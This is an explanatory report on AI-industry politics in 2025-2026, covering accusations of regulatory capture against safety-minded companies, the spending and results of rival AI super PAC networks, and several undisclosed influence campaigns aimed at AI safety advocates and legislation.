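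In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being afraid of AI. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

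The administration later became more worried itself. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". Less than a year later his department was preparing to review AI models, and the National Security Agency was using one to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This suggests that Anthropic's warnings about hacking were accurate, though it doesn't prove that its motives were pure.

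Some academics were still unconvinced in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

The accusations grew louder in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Musk called the resulting alarm a "psy op". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the theory behind such claims, which is that public fear leads to regulation that makes it too expensive for new companies to compete. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that some groups warning about AI get money from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic.

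The financial ties are real, but Coxon is a poor example of corporate advertising because he accused his own employer of recklessness. Musk's position is also hard to follow, since he has warned about AI for years and welcomed Amodei's slowdown plan only days after making the "psy op" remark.

### Scott Alexander's defense of the warnings

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to three versions of the charge that AI companies warn of danger out of self-interest. The first is that they do it to advertise their products, and the second is that they do it to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is that they want rules that only big, well-connected firms can meet. Alexander calls all three "clearly false".

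His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. If the warnings came from commercial interest, people with no stake in the companies should be much less alarmed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, also turned to activism. Coxon and other former employees probably gave up a lot of money by leaving.

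Alexander then shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI safety strategy with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety. He hoped to make them cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

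The evidence of sincerity is weaker for Brockman. In 2017, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, presented executives with a plan to avoid an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to questions such as "How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a dispute, but Amodei's sincerity doesn't establish that every executive is sincere.

Alexander's last point is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted only light rules to keep out small competitors would take a large risk by telling politicians that its product might kill everyone. Events in 2026 support this. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the warnings by proposing to ban superintelligence, which would destroy much of the companies' expected business. The government also forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline in June.

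### What his defense leaves standing

Amodei's early warnings show that he believes what he says, and Alexander's evidence is enough to dismiss the idea that he invented the danger to make money. But a sincere warning can still help sell a product. When Anthropic says a model is dangerously good at finding security flaws, it is also telling software companies that the model could find theirs. Amodei's early warnings don't show how much Anthropic gains from such statements.

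The distraction charge concerns effects as well as motives, so sincerity doesn't fully answer it either. But the companies' record doesn't fit the charge well. Anthropic supported child-protection rules in Illinois and wants states to keep their power over consumer protection. In 2024, OpenAI did nearly the opposite of what the charge implies when it offered to work with states on deepfakes and bias in hiring while opposing a bill on catastrophic risks.

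The laws passed so far mostly do not apply to small rivals, but mid-sized companies have more reason to worry. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 4% of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million. Amodei's proposed testing rules would probably cost companies more than today's disclosure laws do, so where lawmakers set the threshold would matter more.

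Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could legally coordinate a slowdown. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements can protect the leading companies at customers' expense. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it could also help the current leaders stay ahead.

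Karpf (2026) raises a similar concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He grants that Amodei's fear may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection, since it would give the government power to block models.

Amodei's strategy also lets him see commercial success as good for safety. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this works better when Anthropic leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The belief may be sincere and true, but it gives him a safety reason to do what his investors would want anyway.

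Selection makes such beliefs common among executives. People who conclude that nobody should build advanced AI tend to leave the companies, as Coxon did, while those who think a careful company should build it stay and get promoted. The leaders can then all be honest and still hold views that suit the business. Alexander's evidence can't rule this out, because selection would produce the same evidence.

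### Regulatory capture and safety language

In academic accounts, regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it as a gradual drift that is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all of these features. A regulator may depend on the companies to explain what their models can do and how to test them, even if everyone involved wants good rules.

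Sacks feared that safety warnings would lead to too much regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry that companies use safety work to prevent binding rules. They describe two ways in which a company can use protective technology to lower the cost of the law:

- **Avoidance.** The company designs its technology so that an existing rule is harder to apply. A messaging service that encrypts messages, for example, protects its users' privacy but also spares itself the cost of answering official requests to read them.
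- **Change.** The company uses safety tests and technical methods to steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

Their main example of change is the argument that the science of AI testing is too young to put into law. Amodei told California in 2024 that its "nascency" was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023, when it suggested that governments focus on developing "nascent" testing methods. Google made a different technical argument in Europe, saying that privacy-protecting technologies would make it hard to show that it met the AI Act's data requirements.

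Yew and Judge argue that these technologies can help a company avoid oversight even when they protect people. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related complaint that the government let industry expertise lead the way on AI regulation, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047 "with all their might".

This account fits OpenAI's 2025 offer to replace state regulation with voluntary testing better than Anthropic's position in 2026. Testing is still far from mature, so if Anthropic had cited that only as an excuse, it could have kept doing so. Instead, Amodei now wants compulsory tests and a government that can stop his company from training a model.

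Companies could still capture regulators when officials work out the details. Anthropic and OpenAI will know far more than most regulators about which tests are practical, and OpenAI has already suggested a measure of capability. A government could reduce their influence by funding its own testers and choosing the evaluators, though companies would still have to give those evaluators access to their models.

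## Money in elections

Since 2025 the AI industry has also tried to influence who is elected to Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to the tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). This was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups reported spending on congressional races, a total from *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026).

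Two rival networks spent most of the AI money. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, spent $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, had spent $23.3 million by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

### How the networks are built

Each network has a 501(c)(4) group and three super PACs: a central one, one that supports Democrats, and one that supports Republicans. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm. It had given each $10 million by the end of February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and it gave each another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In October, a fourth super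 PAC, Building the Future, started advertising for candidates who favor data centers.

In the other network, the 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, is the parent organization. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values.

Separate committees help a donor who wants allies in both parties. An election advertisement must name the group that paid for it, and Republican voters may distrust a group that also pays for Democrats. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad in Texas that praised congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors also paid for Think Big's message in Manhattan, which attacked a Democrat for having worked at a company that supplied the immigration authorities.

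A 501(c)(4) group can keep its donors' names private and advertise on an issue all year without mentioning a candidate. Leading the Future's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, received $5 million from the network's lead super PAC in 2025, according to NOTUS. It ran the network's $10 million campaign for preemption. Tallies of election spending exclude the campaign because it did not ask people to vote for or against anyone.

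The structure also affects how much voters can find out about who funds an ad. A voter who looked up a Think Big ad would find Leading the Future among its funders, and then Leading the Future's donors. For a Jobs and Democracy ad from the second quarter, the voter would find $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, whose donors are on record, and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, whose donors mostly are not. Leading the Future's candidate spending is therefore easier to trace than Public First's, although Build American AI is as opaque as Public First Action.

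### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and Public First responded by adopting much the same one. Fairshake also has a Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, and a Democratic one, Protect Progress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

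Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help Republican Bernie Moreno defeat him. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, reports in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that the advertisements were about manufacturing jobs and immigration and did not mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and Fairshake said its efforts were the reason. The next Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, and made progress on a wider bill that the industry wanted, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

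The AI and crypto industries share advisers and funders as well as a method. Josh Vlasto, a longtime Fairshake adviser, co-leads Leading the Future. OpenAI's Chris Lehane helped set up both networks, and Andreessen Horowitz or its founders have funded both. By the time White launched the tracker in 2026, Defend American Jobs and American Mission had spent in seven of the same races and backed the same candidate each time. In an Illinois House primary, AI money was spent supporting one candidate and crypto money attacking an opponent, so no single report showed the industries' combined spending toward the same result.

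The AI networks are still much smaller than Fairshake, which began 2026 with $193 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Who gave the money

| Group | Legal form | Main known donors | Money raised or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PACs and a 501(c)(4) group | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $75.8 million to the super PACs by June 30, 2026 |
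| Meta's committees | Super PACs | Meta | $45 million to one of them |
| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) group | Need not disclose | Need not disclose |
| Public First | Super PACs and a 501(c)(4) group | Anthropic and its employees | $80 million by the end of June 2026, by its own account |
| Guardrails Alliance | Super PAC | Tech workers | $11.7 million |

Four people gave about 99% of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs received. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them, half of what they had promised. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

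The four largest donors gave their own money, but Citation Needed groups donors by employer, so its list of related companies attributes $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million to OpenAI.

Leading the Future has publicly claimed more money than its filings show. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main super PAC reported $50.3 million for that year. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for the whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figures probably include pledges and money for Build American AI. Nearly all of the reported money had arrived by the end of March. Citation Needed's later total of $80.8 million seems to count a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice.

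Meta funds its super PACs from its own accounts. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills that Meta considers onerous, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Meta also backs two other super PACs, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, backs Innovation Council Action, which publishes a scorecard on lawmakers. His support could matter to Republicans even if the group spent very little.

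On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, following its February 2026 gift, according to a Reuters report that Sledge cites. Anthropic barred the group from using its money to influence federal elections. This restriction has limited practical effect, because Anthropic's gift can pay for staff and issue advertising while other donors' money goes to the super PACs, but it does mean that Anthropic did not directly pay for the candidate ads.

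Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million to its network. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also donated to the network, which opposed the one backed by OpenAI's president.

Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organizers, also campaigns for workers' rights and against the influence of AI billionaires. It had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June and raised most of its money later. Elon Musk has given more than any of these donors, $85.2 million by White's count, but his political interests go far beyond AI.

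### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was over New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him through Think Big, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him through Jobs and Democracy PAC. Sataua puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total spent by all the safety-minded super PACs that supported Bores at $19 million.

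Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Neither AI network had backed him, but former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, which made it the most expensive House primary of the year. About two-thirds of that was AI money.

Leading the Future opposed Bores because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed, CNBC reported. By the time of the primary, the network said it supported the final law. Think Big's best-known attack on Bores focused on his work at Palantir rather than on AI regulation, criticizing him for working there while the company did business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores says he left over Palantir's work with the agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

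The Gober ad in Texas also avoided AI, apart from a line about technology investment to "defeat China". White finds that candidates backed by either industry usually campaign on other issues. This makes sense as advertising because few people vote on AI. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although concern about it had grown fastest. But a candidate who wins this way has no mandate on AI policy, and voters may not learn what the donors wanted.

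Neither network got what it wanted in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue the same agenda as Bores. Public First spent more than half its money on Bores, who lost. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech.

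The attacks also probably did not decide the race, since Lasher was the favorite and Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Encode's Nathan Calvin pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin opposes the network, but his explanation fits the spending figures.

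### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

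Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the most widely quoted account of the results, reported on November 4 that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

White's *Election results* relies on published race ratings. It counts races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" as competitive. In races rated "Likely" or "Solid", it counts money for the favorite as backing a likely or safe winner. This is a sensible way to separate real contests from easy wins, though any such line is partly a matter of judgment.

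The combined total is a poor measure of AI groups' spending. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a single race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran again and won. In the nine losses that White itemizes, AI groups spent only about $7 million. Some of this came from Public First, and over $2 million came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks. White also counts a win for one AI group as a win for "their side", while acknowledging that the other groups might not see it that way.

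The figures for the two AI networks in some of the closest races, from Sataua and White, give a clearer picture:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | None reported | Buckhout lost |
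| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In these seven races, Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of four attempts, and Public First in two of four. The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won there, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", so the money may have hurt Graham as well as helped. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

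Public First says it spent more than $63 million in total, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Citation Needed's tally is $23.3 million, but it covers only spending for or against federal candidates up to late October. The difference is probably issue advertising, state races and late spending. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost, including some supported by Public First.

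Leading the Future measures success by the number of allies it has in Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July that it would "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By then 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, and two had not yet had theirs. Many were running in safe seats, so by this measure the network also did well in November, even though it lost most of the close races.

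### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a super PAC spends $100,000 supporting each of 20 members of Congress who each have a 95% chance of re-election. Even if the money changes no votes, about 19 of them should win, and the super PAC can then advertise a 95% success rate.

Fairshake's spokesman reported wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost.

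Public First's record in the primaries is misleading for the same reason. By early July it had won 10 of the 11 races it had entered, according to CNBC. But nearly two-thirds of its spending had gone to the one it lost, the Bores race.

Counting only competitive races removes the easy wins, but it still doesn't show whether the money changed the results. Donors choose candidates partly because they expect them to win, and other groups are usually spending on the same race. National politics also affects outcomes. Fairshake and its allies spent $40 million against Brown in 2024, and the crypto industry spent $64 million against him in 2026. He lost in 2024 but won in 2026, when Democrats took both chambers of Congress.

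The AI industry's losses have a similar explanation, since most of its losing candidates in close races were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026) adds in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in some important races. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham lost by 4.4 percentage points, and the result doesn't show whether the AI money widened or narrowed the margin.

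The money may therefore have had an effect. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter in a House primary with few voters and little news coverage, and the networks spent most of their money in such races. A member of Congress who would have been elected anyway can also be grateful for the support.

### Deterrence or ordinary participation

Many critics think the spending is mainly meant to frighten lawmakers. By defeating one sponsor of a strict bill, a super PAC could deter hundreds of other politicians from supporting similar bills. After the 2024 election, Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

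The best evidence for deterrence is how Leading the Future chose its targets. It spent money supporting 49 candidates for Congress, but almost all of the $8.2 million it spent opposing candidates went toward defeating Bores. He was a state legislator who would have been one of 435 members of the House, and the network had accepted the final version of his law. Spending that much to keep one vote out of Congress would make little sense unless the network also wanted other lawmakers to notice.

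Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the same point to Rogelberg, saying these PACs' strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warns lawmakers not to regulate AI without the industry, while Public First promises to support those who do.

So far the warning hasn't worked very well. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously after Leading the Future spent months attacking Bores. Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a state Senate race in Utah. According to Stan, even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

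However, successful deterrence would be hard to detect, because there may be no record of why a legislator decided not to introduce a bill or quietly removed an audit requirement from one. Fairshake's influence in Congress after 2024 also depended on members it had never targeted.

The other view is that this is ordinary politics, because the spending is legal, each side says openly what it wants, and voters still decide. The networks' policy positions are closer than their campaigns suggest. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future did not oppose state laws as such, and Carson said preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Both networks want to protect children online.

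The Bores race also fits the ordinary-politics view better than critics of the industry sometimes admit. Safety groups spent more than twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent to attack him. A lawmaker who watched the race might reasonably conclude that proposing AI rules attracts more money in support than in opposition. Without Public First, the attacks on Bores would have been a much stronger warning to other lawmakers, which is a fair argument for the group's existence.

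But this is not ordinary participation by citizens, even though both sides spend money. Four donors provided nearly all of Leading the Future's reported money, and Public First relies heavily on a rival company, Anthropic, and its staff. Campaign Legal Center argues that spending on this scale drowns out everyone else. Voters who dislike data centers, or parents worried about chatbots, have no network of comparable size. White also suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would disadvantage its competitors. If so, its money does not simply represent the public's side of the argument.

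The two views fit different parts of the spending. Leading the Future spent most of its money supporting friendly candidates in both parties, as many industries do, but its campaign against Bores looks like deterrence. Lawmakers considering a strict AI bill in 2027 will know that the group ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns of that size.

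## Undisclosed messaging and campaigns against safety advocates

Much political messaging about AI outside election advertising does not name its sponsor, and in 2026 journalists and watchdogs uncovered several campaigns whose audiences could not tell who was paying. The best-documented cases are linked to Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) arm of Leading the Future, and its contractors, and one is linked to OpenAI. Meanwhile, investors, executives and White House officials openly accused safety advocates of running a billionaire-funded campaign.

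### Two fake accounts on X

The anonymous X accounts "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers political influencers, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project connected both to Build American AI, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete.

The account "John Doomer" posed as someone terrified of AI. It posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911" and compared Sam Altman to a caterpillar that "murders insects". It also predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers' cooling. Other posts from the network of accounts used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for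 Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*.

The rifle picture appeared two weeks before a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan on suspicion of the attack (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the attack on incendiary language from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). At least some of the incendiary language online came from a contractor for the industry's advocacy group. The dryer lint reads like parody, but someone who saw only the rifle could not have known that it was a joke or who had made it.

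The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, says that almost everyone who amplified the accounts was affiliated with Leading the Future. It names the network's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. This is weak evidence of who ran the accounts, since people who agree with a post often share it without knowing who wrote it. But Transformer reported that Build American AI admitted in June that an "outside vendor" was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and The Midas Project had exposed.

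The admission doesn't show whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts, but the group hired the vendor and is accountable for the vendor's work on its behalf. OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no money or other support. A spokesperson added that Greg and Anna Brockman had not donated to Build American AI. They may not have given to it directly, but they are among the main donors to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

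### Paid videos about China

Lorenz found the influencer campaign because a marketing agency tried to recruit her. She reported in WIRED in May 2026 that agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Build American AI paid for the campaign, and an agency called SM4 ran it. An SM4 employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans.

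IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the campaign encouraged influencers to talk about risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. One sample script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!", according to the newsletter commentary *The Influence Machine*. The agencies looked for women who made lifestyle and family videos for left-leaning audiences. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied.

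This case is easier to prove than most because Lorenz received the offer herself and the agency's staff explained it to her. The agency also told her that it reported directly to Vlasto. If so, Leading the Future's leadership was responsible for the campaign along with its nonprofit arm. OpenAI's denial of any affiliation covered this campaign too. Lehane later told reporters that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics".

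Altman and Dario Amodei also warn about China, but they do so under their own names, so people can judge what they say knowing which companies they run. Someone who follows a creator for parenting tips would hear the same warning in these videos as if it were a friend's opinion. A line naming Build American AI would have been easy to add, but it would probably have made the videos less persuasive to the left-leaning viewers they were meant for.

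### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Encode's Nathan Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was writing about a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston, who could find no sign that Chen existed. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site's publicly visible code included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft", a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a log of each article's editing. The last step before publication took a median of 10 seconds. An AI detector flagged 91 of the site's 94 articles as wholly or partly machine-written.

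About 15% of the articles were about AI, and these criticized Anthropic, state regulation and safety campaigners. One was about John Sherman, an advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus asked the clients of Sherman's consulting firm whether they would keep working with him. "Michael Chen" had contacted PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, in February.

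Johnston's evidence that AI wrote the site is strong. His evidence about who was behind it is more circumstantial:

- Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, was one of very few people to share the site's articles on X. The articles often favored Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes.
- Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client.
- Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

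Futurism said this was "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future then said that it had not known about the site, and that it had dismissed a "third-party vendor" that "used it without our knowledge". This confirms that a contractor for the network used Acutus, but not that "OpenAI's super PAC" was funding the site, as Johnston's headline said it appeared to be. The site's many articles on drug prices, cryptocurrency and Senate races suggest that it served several clients.

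PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* went further and said the trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI. The evidence leads only as far as a vendor for a network that OpenAI's president helped fund, not to the company itself. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site and that it stopped publishing.

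Leading the Future's explanation is harder to accept because it had to give a similar one about the fake X accounts a few weeks later. One rogue contractor can surprise any organization, but after the first incident the network had good reason to check what its other contractors were doing.

### Campaigns with no known payer

Early in 2026, more than a dozen conservative accounts on X attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, within 27 hours of each other. They used the same talking points, and two made the same typing error. In late February, five accounts posted seven similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate data centers, again over about 27 hours. In every post, they warned of higher costs and urged people to stop the bill. It still passed its first committee by 24 votes to 1.

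In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston suspects that Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, was behind the campaign. Four of the five accounts had taken part in an earlier campaign it ran. He doesn't know who paid, if anyone did, but he thinks Nvidia is a likely suspect because it openly opposed the chip bill and would profit from more data centers. That potential profit doesn't show that Nvidia paid, since utilities and construction firms would also benefit.

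In November, Model Republic, The Midas Project's news site, published a larger investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid over the previous year or more to promote articles favorable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appeared to run through the marketing company Urban Legend. Most posts had no advertising label, though one carried a label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks backs.

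Johnston had to rely on typing errors and posting times because influencers are not required to disclose who pays for their posts about legislation. As a result, the public can usually identify a sponsor only if someone involved talks or makes a mistake.

### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

OpenAI took part in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition directly, not through a super PAC or outside donor. In 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed rival California ballot measures on chatbots and children. OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into one measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced the partnership in a press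 release.

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort, the Wall Street Journal reported. The coalition then asked child-safety groups for support. Neither its messages to them nor its website mentioned OpenAI, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation that Gizmodo summarized. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI.

Accounts of the outreach differ in detail. Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog also summarized the investigation, says that emails in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and that OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer. It says the fine print was gone by March. Two of the 14 listed members resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. One nonprofit leader called it "a very grimy feeling", according to *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*.

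Futurism called the coalition a "front group", which overstates the secrecy, because anyone who looked could have found OpenAI's connection to it. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign filing, gives the coalition's official name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a second sponsor. Local television also reported that OpenAI was joining forces with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

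But a small nonprofit that gets an email from a parents' coalition does not usually search campaign filings before answering, and these groups needed to know about OpenAI's role. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). EPIC and other advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue. Groups were therefore lending their names to the measure without knowing that its sponsor was the defendant in such cases. OpenAI disclosed its role where the law required it but left it out where disclosure might have reduced support for the campaign, and three months later it publicly condemned astroturfing.

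### "Doomers" and effective altruists

Much of the campaign against safety advocates is open. The most common label for them is "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, followed by "effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and its wealthiest donors have funded much of the research and advocacy on AI safety.

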